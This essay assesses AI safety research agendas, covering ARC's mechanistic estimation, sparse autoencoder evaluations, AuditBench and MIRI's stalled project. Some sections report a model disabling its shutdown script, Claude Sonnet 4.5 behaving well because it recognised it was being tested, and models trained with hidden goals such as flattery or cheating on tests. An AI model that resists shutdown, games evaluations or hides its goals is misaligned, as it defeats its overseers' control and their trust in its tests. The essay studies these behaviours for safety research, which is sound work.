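### A standard to beat: random sampling

In 2025 ARC adopted random sampling as its benchmark, which means running a network on many random inputs and averaging the results. ARC proposed that an algorithm given the network's weights and a good explanation of them should always be able to do at least as well with the same amount of compute. It called this the matching sampling principle.

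Suppose a detector raises an alarm only when three independent conditions all hold, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of holding. The alarm then has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, so estimating this by running the system would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Someone who understood the structure could estimate the three probabilities separately, with about three million samples in total, and multiply them.

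To state the principle more exactly, let M be a network with weights θ. The average of 1/ε² random samples has an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the network's output. The principle is that every type of network has an estimator G, and every choice of weights has an explanation π of roughly the same length as the weights or shorter, such that

(G(θ, π, ε) − E[M(x)])² ≤ ε² · Var[M(x)]

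and G takes no longer than sampling would, up to a constant factor. As it stands, the explanation could cheat by simply containing the answer. ARC's final version therefore gives the network a second, random input and requires G to do well on average over its values, so that one explanation has to help with many questions.

G must also be "mechanistic", which ARC has not formally defined. The idea is that G never extrapolates from inputs it has checked to inputs it has not. Suppose a network outputs 1 on all hundred inputs tested. Sampling would then give an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic estimator whose estimate was otherwise 0 would correct it only for those hundred inputs, and would raise its estimate for the rest only if the explanation showed why their outputs should be higher.

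An explanation is useful in practice only if it can be found, so a stronger version of the principle requires an algorithm to find it in about the time that training takes. ARC suggests that avoiding catastrophe would be well worth doubling the cost of training.

### Results on random networks

Jacob Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* (2025) describes ARC's earlier attempts to estimate the chance of rare outputs from small transformers, the kind of network used in today's language models. Methods that used the weights beat naive sampling. ARC then moved to simpler networks with random weights, where it could hope to prove results.

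Its main result so far concerns multilayer perceptrons, which pass numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers by a table of weights and then applies a simple function, such as replacing negative values with zero. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates the average output of such a network without running it on any input. It starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes the distribution's cumulants, a series of statistics that begins with the mean and variance and continues with measures of finer departures from a bell curve. Including higher-order cumulants makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation.

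For a network with n units in each layer and a fixed number of layers, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm takes time proportional to only n/ε² for the same accuracy, if ε is small enough and the simple function is a polynomial. In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the algorithm sometimes needed less than a hundredth as many arithmetic operations as sampling.

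The advantage was larger for rare events. With about as much arithmetic as N samples would take, the method sometimes came within 30% of the true probability of an event a hundred times rarer than one in N, which would almost certainly not appear in N samples. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) also reports that the code often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody has optimised it for real hardware. The team managed to train a small network on the method's estimates, but this did not beat ordinary training.

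This is a real result, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) committed to the standard before it had finished the proof. ARC had described the general family of methods in 2022, but says it found the details that made this one accurate only because it had set out to beat sampling. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) reports similar methods for a few other random problems, such as counting the solutions of random logical formulas.

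The result is much weaker evidence about the whole agenda. Random weights have no learned structure, so the explanation π is empty in these problems. The result shows that an estimator can match sampling when there is nothing to explain. It didn't depend on the assumption Christiano most doubts, that an algorithm can find explanations for trained networks with a reasonable amount of computation, so ARC could have produced the same paper even if that assumption were false. ARC compares the problem to a proof by induction, in which random networks are part of the base case and each step of training would be the much harder inductive step.

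### The contest

In May 2026 ARC invited others to compete with its method. In the White-Box Estimation Challenge, run with the competition platform AIcrowd, entrants write a program that receives the weights of a random network and estimates the average output of each unit in its last layer. Entrants may use any method, including sampling. AIcrowd counts the program's arithmetic operations, so faster hardware does not help, and decides the main prizes on networks that no entrant has seen. ARC said beforehand that it "strongly" expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic (Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, 2026). It also said that its own methods broke down as networks got deeper.

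Phase 1 used networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep, and sampling did better than ARC's approach. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods tended to be variations on sampling. In a participant's August survey, *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), the simplest form of ARC's approach, which tracks only means and covariances, had about 40 times the squared error of plain sampling. The third-order version got worse at an increasing rate as depth doubled. The survey covers only published methods, and the top teams had published nothing.

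For Phase 2 the organisers made the networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep, and said openly that they wanted to make ARC's kind of method more competitive. Wu and colleagues conjecture that their method's error depends on the ratio of depth to width, raised to a power equal to the highest order of cumulant tracked. That ratio was 1 to 64 in the paper's main example, 1 to 8 in Phase 1 and 1 to 64 again in Phase 2. Submissions closed on 17 October 2026, with the winners due on 15 November. Even a clear win for mechanistic methods in Phase 2 would only support the claim that they win on networks that are wide enough for their depth, which is narrower than the claim ARC started with.

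Phase 1 should probably not count much against ARC. The contest lasted about six weeks and used a depth where ARC had already admitted weakness, so ARC was likely to lose whether or not its agenda was viable. The prediction was also hard to test, because it was about the best possible algorithm and had no date attached, while a contest only compares the algorithms submitted. The matching sampling principle allows any constant factor, so a defeat at one network size cannot refute it. ARC had built a careful test with fixed rules and a public score, but had not said what result would lower its confidence.

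### Christiano's two bets

Christiano's statement on returning as executive director, later in 2026, comes closest to the record described at the start of this section. Christiano names the two bets ARC is making, that explanations exist and that finding them is feasible. The second bet is that explaining a network's complicated behaviour is not much harder than it was for gradient descent to find that behaviour. The main evidence is that people have usually managed to explain the surprising patterns they found in mathematics. This is weak support for a claim about networks with a trillion weights, because mathematicians work mostly on patterns that interest them and seem within reach.

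To meet the statement's ambitious goals, ARC's methods would have to find explanations automatically, work on models trained on real-world data, and answer questions that sampling cannot. Christiano estimates about a 10% chance that they will do all this before AI makes the researchers' own labour obsolete.

If "very likely" means 90% and "less than 50-50" means 45%, there is about a 40% chance that both bets hold. The overall 10% then implies that ARC has only about a one in four chance of finishing in time even if both are right. A missed milestone could therefore mean that the idea is wrong or that the work is slow. A team would want to respond differently to each, so it should decide beforehand how to tell them apart.

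Christiano's estimate of the benefit, a cut in the risk of AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%, can also show how much a missed milestone would reduce the expected benefit. If we assume for simplicity that all of the benefit comes through the ambitious goals, although Christiano counts smaller benefits too, success would have to cut the risk by four percentage points. If a sharp milestone were missed and the 10% chance of success fell to 2.7%, the expected benefit would fall from 0.4 points to about 0.1. That might still be worth the staff's time, depending on what else they could do with it.

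The statement is weakest on the stopping condition. Christiano's window of 6 to 12 months for discovering a failure ends in 2027. Suppose an unviable agenda has a 50% chance of showing its failure by then, and a viable one has no chance of showing such a failure. A year without one would then raise the 10% probability of viability to about 18%. But people can make this update only if they know beforehand what the failure would look like, and the statement does not describe it.

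In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published on 16 November, Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. On that estimate, a verdict on the agenda that takes the full 12 months might well arrive too late to use.

### Have ARC's revisions been progressive?

After returning, Christiano answered Matolcsi's objections. He recalled that in 2025 ARC had expected to treat even some logical facts as brute regularities, such as the rule that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. ARC now aims to explain everything about a purely computational system. If a chess program is 96.2% less likely to win against a given opponent after losing its queen, ARC should be able to derive that number more accurately than by playing a set of games. It should accept brute facts only where data come from an unknown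 source, as "Obama" does.

Christiano uses simplicity to separate harmless brute facts from dangerous ones. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is very simple to state. The claim "This model always behaves well when asked" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a method that favors simple facts should not accept it as a starting point.

Christiano also thinks that ARC no longer needs capacity allocation for explaining the model. A single explanation, about as large as the network, should capture the structure that training put into the network, and the estimator handles unimportant details by computing for longer. ARC still has a smaller version of the problem, because it must choose which facts about the outside world to learn. Christiano largely agrees with Matolcsi about systems that build or direct other agents. ARC's method would not guarantee that an aligned AI builds aligned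 successors.

Lakatos would have asked whether these changes lead to new predictions, and whether anyone has confirmed them. They do lead to more predictions. Under its 2025 position, ARC could call any unexplained behaviour an empirical regularity, and Christiano acknowledges that it has now given up that excuse for purely computational systems. This makes the agenda easier to refute, whereas merely patching a theory makes it harder to refute.

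The confirmations are weaker. The move to matching sampling was a success, leading to a proof and to experiments on random networks. No results yet support the answers to Matolcsi, who thanked Christiano for the update but was by then too far from the work to assess it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also hasn't met the condition that Matolcsi set in 2025, because the random networks in its paper had not learned any task. In November 2025 ARC reported substantial but incomplete progress on networks with one hidden layer, in which only the last set of weights had been trained. ARC's blog lists no finished result of that kind, and no post later than June 2026.

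In that June post, ARC's Michael Winer calls many of the ideas about finding structure in a network "half-baked". ARC has spent very little time on real-world data, although he thinks the problem has become a series of bounded technical questions. Mechanistic anomaly detection is mostly on hold. Nobody has managed to state it as a precise conjecture, and Winer cannot say how it would work or find a colleague who can. He marks it as optional in his list of what the plan needs.

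Anomaly detection was ARC's most direct answer to the tampered cameras, so the problem ARC began with is now peripheral to its agenda. Lakatos worried about this kind of drift in Carnap's work. ARC's case looks more like a postponement, because estimating the chance of a catastrophe would be valuable in its own right, but somebody should keep track of the postponed problem.

The post also relies on ARC having access to a network from the start of training, an assumption that is not among Christiano's two bets. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that reading its code reveals nothing more than running it would. A network's weights could in principle hide their structure in the same way, so ARC plans to watch the structure form during training. Matolcsi had raised the case of a developer who only adds further training to an old model, and thought that ARC saw this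 as possibly fatal to the plan. A complete list of the assumptions ARC's plan depends on would include early access, with its own probability.

On balance, ARC's revisions look progressive in what they predict, but only slightly progressive in what anyone has confirmed. Its staff have already supplied most of a stopping condition. Christiano expects that if ARC fails, it will probably fail even at explaining networks in well-defined computational settings, such as working with a Python interpreter. Matolcsi wanted one method that explains several trained networks doing different tasks. Together, these suggest a milestone in which, by mid-2027, a single ARC method would match sampling, for the same amount of computing, on networks that gradient descent has trained on at least two unrelated computational tasks. Finding the explanations would take no more computing than the training did.

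If mid-2027 is too early, as ARC might object, and a viable agenda could easily miss that deadline, then missing it would be only weak evidence against the agenda. ARC would then have no good reason to expect to learn within 12 months whether the agenda is viable, unless it could name another result that would be stronger evidence.

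## Measuring whether the agenda makes useful tasks easier

ARC can compare its method with random sampling because both estimate the same number. Interpretability researchers have no such number, and they can't measure how close they are to a complete explanation of a large language model because nobody knows what one would look like. They can instead measure whether their partial understanding already makes some useful task easier.

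Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team was late to test its work on practical tasks. It spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders by a score that its members later decided was not very informative. When they did try the autoencoders on practical tasks, simpler methods usually worked better. By December 2025 the team had given up on reverse-engineering whole networks and was urging other researchers to test their work on such tasks.

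### Proxy tasks, baselines and time limits

A proxy task is a measurable task on today's models that stands in for a goal researchers cannot test yet. If the goal is to catch a future AI that hides its intentions, the proxy might be to uncover an objective that somebody deliberately trained into a current model. The DeepMind team asks whether success at the task would make it believe the goal was closer, and picks another task if not.

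Success means little unless it is compared with a baseline, the simplest existing method for the same job. Baselines for language models often take very little effort. A researcher can ask the model directly, read the reasoning it writes before answering, or prefill its reply, which means writing the first words and letting the model continue. A linear probe takes slightly more work. It is a weighted sum of the model's internal activations, with weights fitted to labelled examples so that the sum is high for, say, harmful requests and low for harmless ones.

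The DeepMind team tries simple methods first and builds something complicated only if they fail. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down while it was solving maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning, guessed that two of its instructions conflicted, and changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first. Gemini then complied every time, and the team did not need to examine the network's internals.

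Exploratory work often has no task at first, so the team gives it a time limit. It aims to find out within two weeks whether a direction looks promising. When the time is up, the researchers try to show that their findings make some task possible, even one they had not thought of before. They may extend the limit once, by another fixed period, preferably after talking to someone outside the project. The team accepts that some work, such as designing new architectures, needs longer. Researchers can succeed more easily at a task they choose afterwards, so success should lead the team to give the project more time but not to become much more confident in it.

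A proxy can stop tracking the goal once people optimize for it. The team's example is a lie detector that catches only models that write something like "I should lie now". It would score perfectly on a badly designed benchmark but miss any competent liar. Researchers can guard against this by repeatedly asking how a method could score well on the proxy without getting closer to the goal, and by testing the method on a different kind of data.

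### What a sparse autoencoder does

A neuron is a single number that a network computes for each input, such as a piece of text or an image. Many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, which made it hard to understand a network in the obvious way, by working out what each neuron responds to. In a network that classified images, for example, the same neuron became active for a cat's face and for the front end of a car. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron was not "a natural unit for human understanding". The leading explanation for these mixed responses was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a pattern across many neurons, so each neuron is part of many patterns.

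A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to undo this mixing. It takes the list of activations x at one point in the model and computes a much longer list z, then uses z to rebuild x:

z = f(Wx + b), x̂ = Vz + c

Training adjusts W, V, b and c to minimize ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·S(z). The first term is the reconstruction error. S(z) grows with the number of nonzero entries in z, and λ sets its weight. The resulting z has perhaps a million entries, called latents, of which only a few dozen or a few hundred are active at once. Researchers look at the texts that activate a latent and try to name it, for example "mentions of living rooms".

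If this had worked as people hoped, they could have read any activation in any model, and nearly every other problem in interpretability would have become easier. So it was reasonable to put a lot of resources into testing it.

### Why better reconstruction taught little

Between October 2023 and December 2024, researchers published at least eight sparse autoencoder designs and judged them mainly by reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity, which is easy to measure and improve. But nobody expected perfect reconstruction, and nobody could say how much error was acceptable or what slightly reducing it would make possible. The DeepMind team recalled that in the six months after Anthropic's 2023 paper, it had learned little about whether autoencoders could produce a readable representation.

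The scores also overstated how well the tool worked. Replacing a model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction makes the model worse at predicting text. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that doing this at a single layer usually harmed prediction as much as training the model with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power would. Papers tended to obscure this by reporting the increase in prediction error on a linear scale, even though the same increase is much more serious in a good model than in a poor one.

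A sparse autoencoder can have low reconstruction error without its latents matching the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes a test on artificial data built from known features. Three of four leading designs accounted for about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features.

### Probes on unfamiliar data

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted a task that could be described without mentioning interpretability, and on which they thought autoencoders would have an advantage. They chose detecting harmful requests, including those disguised by "jailbreaks", which are prompts that trick a model into complying. An ordinary probe can rely on accidental patterns in its training data. The researchers predicted that a probe limited to a few meaningful latents would be less likely to do this, and would therefore work better on unfamiliar prompts.

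They trained both kinds of probe on the activations of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model as it processed about 4,000 prompts from public datasets of harmful and harmless requests. Some prompts used jailbreaks, and others were harmless requests about harmful text, such as a request to count its words. The final test used about 3,900 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless requests about harmful text that were not in either probe's training data.

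On the unfamiliar prompts, the linear probe's AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, was above 0.999. A probe using one autoencoder latent could not fit the training data. A probe using about 20 latents matched the linear probe on familiar prompts but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of the prediction. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed about half the gap.

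The scores are less clear evidence against autoencoders than they seem. The researchers were no longer sure that even a perfect autoencoder should beat the linear probe, since "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. They had also used the latents to discover that only the harmless examples in their data contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by looking for question marks. Fixing this flaw helped the linear probe too, which slightly biased the comparison against the autoencoders.

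Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a much broader comparison on 113 datasets, with tasks ranging from spotting front-page headlines to judging logical entailment. They imagined a practitioner who picks whichever of five standard methods does best on a validation set, then checked whether adding autoencoder probes to the choices improved the practitioner's results on fresh data. With plenty of data, the practitioner picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and did slightly worse on average than without the autoencoder probes. The probes also gave no overall advantage with scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels or unfamiliar inputs. For example, one latent that detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English did not respond to it in French.

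The study also shows how a weak baseline can produce a false success. Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a small advantage for autoencoders on a single dataset, using probes that took in every word of the prompt rather than only the last. When Kantamneni and colleagues also used every word, the share of datasets on which autoencoders won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then gave the baseline a comparable way to combine information across words, and the share fell to 8.7%. They wrote in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that promising results kept disappearing when they tried hard to find a strong alternative, even though they had wanted the autoencoders to win.

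Newer designs had lower reconstruction error, but they improved probing only slightly, and the improvement was not statistically significant.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to make two small Gemma models forget biology that could help someone build a weapon. They tested the models on multiple-choice questions. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four answers, which left 172 of 1,273 questions for one model.

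The researchers then picked out latents that were active on dangerous biology and rarely active elsewhere. Setting these to zero whenever they became active had no noticeable effect, but forcing them to large negative values made the model fail the questions. For a similar amount of forgetting, this damaged the model's answers on unrelated subjects more than an existing method that retrains some of the weights did, but it damaged the model's prediction of ordinary text less. Another paper, *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025), has since defended a modified version of the technique.

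The task itself may be a poor proxy. The retrained model answered "A" to 62% of the questions, against 25% for the original, which looks more like disruption than forgetting. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) later examined models that had supposedly forgotten facts about cybersecurity after training with other methods. They found that most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A model can pass the test with the knowledge still hidden inside it, so the test is of little use to a developer who wants the knowledge removed.

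### Finding hidden behaviours

Auditing games are closer to what interpretability is for. One group trains a model to have a hidden goal or habit, and another group tries to discover it. In an early game, three of four human teams found the hidden goal. However, the teams could search a dataset that contained some obviously suspicious training documents, so part of the success came from searching the data.

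In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human auditors with an AI agent so they could repeat the game many times. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and trained away most of the models' willingness to confess. The agent got ten guesses at the behaviour, and the researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool set.

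The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with only ordinary chat. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another AI to write many varied openings of text for the model to continue, and did not examine the model's internals. Two similar tools came next, at 53.2% and 51.6%. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model.

Seeing the autoencoder's latents did help the agent in one case. For one of the models with a hidden hostility to AI regulation, the agent's success rose from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16 when it could see the latents, several of which concerned regulation and government. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with each of two text-generating tools. In other cases, the latents were relevant to the answer but the agent failed to use them. When a model had learned to cheat on programming tests, the autoencoder returned latents about test formats, but the agent kept asking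 general questions about puzzles. A better agent might therefore get more out of the same tool.

The ranking of tools also depends on the game. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations in ordinary words. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that oracles beat every earlier interpretability tool at extracting secrets, with 21% accuracy against 4% in one test. In AuditBench, they were among the best tools that look inside a model, but did worse than the best tools that don't. On the hardest group of models, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

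All these behaviours are artificial. Training a model narrowly on one habit may leave traces that are easier to find than those of a habit that arises by itself, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool's advantage carries over to natural behaviours. AuditBench is good evidence about which tools to try first, but much weaker evidence about how often they would catch a real problem.

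### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit

While Anthropic was preparing to release Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it found that the rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing alignment tests had fallen to 0%. This was a problem because the model had become much better at detecting when it was being tested, and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass.

A team at Anthropic led by Jack Lindsey tried to suppress this test awareness by changing the model's internal activations. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes two methods. One used latents from sparse autoencoders. The other used pairs of texts that differed mainly in whether they described a scenario as real or fictional. Subtracting the activations for one text from those for the other gives a steering vector, which researchers can subtract from the model's activations as it runs to reduce test awareness. With test awareness partly suppressed,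 the measured rate of misalignment rose to about 8%.

The DeepMind team reports that the autoencoders did no better here than simple steering, although a year earlier the team would have expected them to do better. The autoencoders were still useful for noticing the problem, because they showed that latents related to testing had become more active during training.

The 8% should be read with caution because the steering vector may have had effects its makers did not intend, including directly making the model behave worse, though the DeepMind team thought this unlikely. The result also does not show that the model was secretly malicious, since according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, it remained at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models even with its awareness suppressed. But a standard safety test had stopped working, and researchers who studied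 the model's internals repaired it, at least partly, before release. This repair is a stronger case for interpretability than any of the reconstruction scores, and it did not require understanding the whole network.

### Google DeepMind changes course

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues announced that they were deprioritising autoencoders. They wrote that their own experiment alone would not have persuaded them, but other groups had found similar results in probing, unlearning and steering, and the few clear successes came mostly from rather contrived settings. They reasoned that if autoencoders were a great step forward, it should not be so hard to find a task where the method beat the alternatives.

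They also said, in general terms, that they might return to the work if a particularly important and tractable research direction emerged, or if there was significant progress on the tool's core problems. They still recommended autoencoders for exploring a model or dataset when researchers don't know what to look for. When researchers do know, they thought it better to collect examples and train a probe.

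The December 2025 post went further and questioned the agenda's goal rather than one tool. The team pointed out that the useful results of recent years had come from very incomplete understanding, while near-complete reverse-engineering still looked far out of reach. It could not rule out that more time would change this, but powerful AI might arrive soon, and nobody had yet tried the obvious methods on many urgent problems with current models.

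The autoencoder results support the team's decision about the tool better than its decision to drop the goal of reverse-engineering a network. A few fair comparisons can show that a tool is not worth the resources it requires, but they are much weaker evidence about whether anyone could reach that goal with a different tool. The team's case for dropping the goal rests mainly on the time available and the value of the alternatives.

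### The case for the ambitious goal

Leo Gao begins his defence of full understanding with an analogy from programming. A programmer looking for a fault can print a few values at a time and guess, or can use a debugger to see what the program is doing, which often reveals that several guesses were wrong at once. Gao expects future AI to differ greatly from today's, and thinks that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to see when it is about to fail.

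Gao agrees that the field needs measurement but wants it to measure explanations. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* proposes a test that replaces a model's real activations with those a written explanation predicts, then checks whether the model still performs well. Another test checks whether a circuit can do its job alone. Gao's group sets each part of the model outside the circuit to its average value over all the training data. Earlier work averaged over examples of the task itself, which can leave information about the task in the parts meant to be removed.

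The circuits that pass are small enough to understand in about a day, but a neuron chosen at random from one of these specially trained models is generally much harder to interpret than those in the circuits the group picked out. Gao hopes to reach a fully interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, but does not expect the method itself to scale to the largest models. Researchers might instead use it to learn what to look for in them.

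Task scores can also favour quick gains over understanding. The linear probe for harmful requests easily beat the autoencoder, but it does not show why a request is harmful or when the probe will fail. A field that rewards whatever beats the current baseline will get more probes, and may never produce an explanation that takes ten years to become useful. One commenter on Gao's essay added that optimising against a simple detector pushes the model to hide what the detector picks up. Methods based on a real understanding might keep working for longer under that pressure.

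Lindsey, whose team did the Sonnet 4.5 work, finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help during the research. The team starts from a puzzling behaviour, tries whatever comes to mind until someone understands it, and only then looks for a task that the insight improves. The DeepMind team considers Lindsey's group unusually successful at this, but doubts that most researchers could safely copy the approach.

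The DeepMind team replied to the charge that this amounts to giving up by saying that it had given up only on complete reverse-engineering, not on making AI safe. It conceded that undirected science may produce the largest breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of the field should do it. But they think researchers are already drawn to such work more than its results justify, and more often persist too long than stop too soon. They also say that tasks don't have to be narrow. Finding a model's hidden goal tests understanding, and so does predicting what will happen when a researcher changes something inside the model. Researchers could even avoid reading the model's answers, to imitate studying an AI too clever for people to follow.

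This answers the complaint about narrowness fairly well, but the complaint about time less well, because a method that needs ten years will fail almost any check made after two weeks, however good the task is. On the other side, every method scores zero on Gao's strictest tests, so researchers can't yet use them to compare methods. Gao accepts this and uses weaker tests in the meantime.

In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set a target for the whole field of interpretability, which was to be able to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. That year is less than a month away, and the public evidence falls well short of the target. In AuditBench, the tools that look inside the model found the hidden behaviour in fewer than half of the runs on average, even on the easiest group of models and with ten guesses per run. Anthropic may have better unpublished tools, and the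 Sonnet 4.5 audit shows that even imperfect ones can matter. But detecting most problems, and detecting them reliably, would both require large improvements.

### Were the neurons readable all along?

Researchers built sparse autoencoders because they believed that single neurons mixed too many concepts to be interpretable. In 2026, several groups found reasons to doubt this. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) reported that a model's own neurons describe its computations as sparsely as autoencoders do, without training a second network.

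In October, Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, made the bolder claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the original evidence for superposition, which Cammarata had helped to find. A famous circuit in an image model seemed to spread a car feature across unrelated dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it, but no later neuron does. Cammarata also argues that in language models, many of a neuron's apparently unrelated responses develop from one another during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain those letters in sequence.

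Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of neurons have one main job if positive and negative activations are counted separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and acknowledges that the numbers depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one job, since "boats" and "the Titanic" could be one concept or two.

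*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, published by Anthropic in November 2026) examined both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron responds to two seemingly unrelated inputs, a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John". In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

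Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports more measurements, all from one model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. An AI judge given a short written description of a neuron could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate it, but this was a fairly easy test because the alternatives were random passages. The paper also reports some neurons that really are mixed.

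In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the switching-off test on 23 models, allowing the same rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needs for each word or part of a word fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest still needs about twenty times as many neurons, because it has so many more in total. Even if each neuron is readable, somebody may have to read more of them as models grow.

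If these findings hold up, the assumption behind the autoencoder work was at least much too strong, and researchers had trained a second, imperfect network to translate what they could largely have read directly. The autoencoders' poor results on practical tasks would still stand, but they would be weaker evidence that reverse-engineering is hopeless, because the translation may have caused them. The team that dropped autoencoders in March 2025 looks right either way, but the case for giving up on reverse-engineering now deserves another look.

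Knowing what each part of a model does is not enough to predict what the whole model will do, especially when it uses thousands of parts for every word. Neurons also need to be put through the practical tests that autoencoders failed, and Shone and Dunlap have begun to do this. Neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but better than a keyword search. They steered models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. This is a respectable start for a method that needs no training or labels, but it does not yet show that reading neurons lets anyone do something that simpler tools cannot.

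## Finding out why progress has stalled

Google DeepMind's team stopped fundamental research on sparse autoencoders ten months before other researchers published evidence that single neurons were largely readable without them. The team could not tell from its test scores alone which of three problems it had. If it had trained its autoencoders badly, it should have trained them better. If the assumption behind the tool was wrong, it made sense to drop the tool and look at the neurons. If networks are too complicated to understand, the team should have abandoned the larger goal of understanding them too.

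An agenda can stall because a team carries out a sound plan badly. It may hire the wrong people, for example, or lose a year to software that keeps breaking. The best evidence of this is another team making progress with the same plan, or the same team speeding up once it fixes the problem. The agenda can then keep its goal, but it needs better management or a different team.

Sometimes progress stalls because the problem is harder than anyone expected. In that case, even competent teams all move slowly, and their intermediate results match the theory's predictions but arrive late. Since nothing is wrong with the idea, whether to narrow or abandon the agenda depends on how much time is left and what else the team could do.

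More time and better staff will not help an agenda that depends on a false assumption. A team can check for this by testing the assumption separately, under the conditions where it is most likely to hold. For example, if ARC's method could not explain even a tiny network trained on a simple task, with computing power to spare, it would be hard to blame the failure on the size of the problem. If the assumption fails such a test, the team should stop the work that depends on it and keep the rest.

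Occasionally somebody proves that no method of a certain kind can work. Such a proof is the clearest explanation available for stalled progress, but it depends on premises, and before giving up, a team should check whether its problem requires all of them.

Slow progress is weak evidence about whether the cause is poor execution, a hard problem or a false assumption. Suppose an assessor thinks the three are equally likely, and expects a disappointing year with probability 0.8 under poor execution and 0.9 under each of the others. After such a year, the probability of poor execution falls only from 33% to 31%. An attempt at the same plan by a second, experienced team would be stronger evidence. Suppose that within six months this team would get a clear result with probability 0.6 if the first team's execution was at fault, 0.1 if the problem is hard, and 0.05 if the assumption is false. Starting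 again from equal probabilities, a clear result would raise the probability of poor execution to 80%, and the lack of one would lower it to 18%.

### MIRI's new directions, 2017 to 2020

Since 2015, MIRI had wanted to run several research programmes at once. According to *MIRI 2017 fundraiser and strategy update* (2017), it began exploring new directions in 2017 while continuing its work on agent foundations. The new ideas came from Nate Soares, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein, who had started a forerunner of the work about two years earlier.

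MIRI's researchers wrote software to test their intuitions, much of it in Haskell, a language suited to abstract mathematical reasoning. Besides the replacement for gradient descent, they were looking for ways to make parts of a machine's thinking transparent. They judged their progress by what MIRI called "deconfusion", roughly the ability to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. Soares warned that the new algorithms would not be classifying images any time soon. At that point, the case that the work was succeeding rested mostly on abstract arguments, with little support from demonstrations. The team was still confident, and the 2018 announcement included the sentence "none of us expect this research to die soon".

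MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) called the year's progress "steady and significant", though slower than the team wanted, partly because of the usual difficulties of developing software. Soares described the steady progress reported in December 2019 as feeling less confused each week than the week before. The team would notice, for example, that one branch of mathematics was the right tool for three problems that had seemed unrelated. This groundwork was taking longer than planned, but Soares still expected exciting results "reasonably soon". MIRI (2019) planned to hire about ten more researchers by the end of 2021.

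A year later, Soares said the project had largely failed, but MIRI (2020) left open whether the cause was the execution, the domain or the theory. Outsiders do not know either, though MIRI's reports contain some hints.

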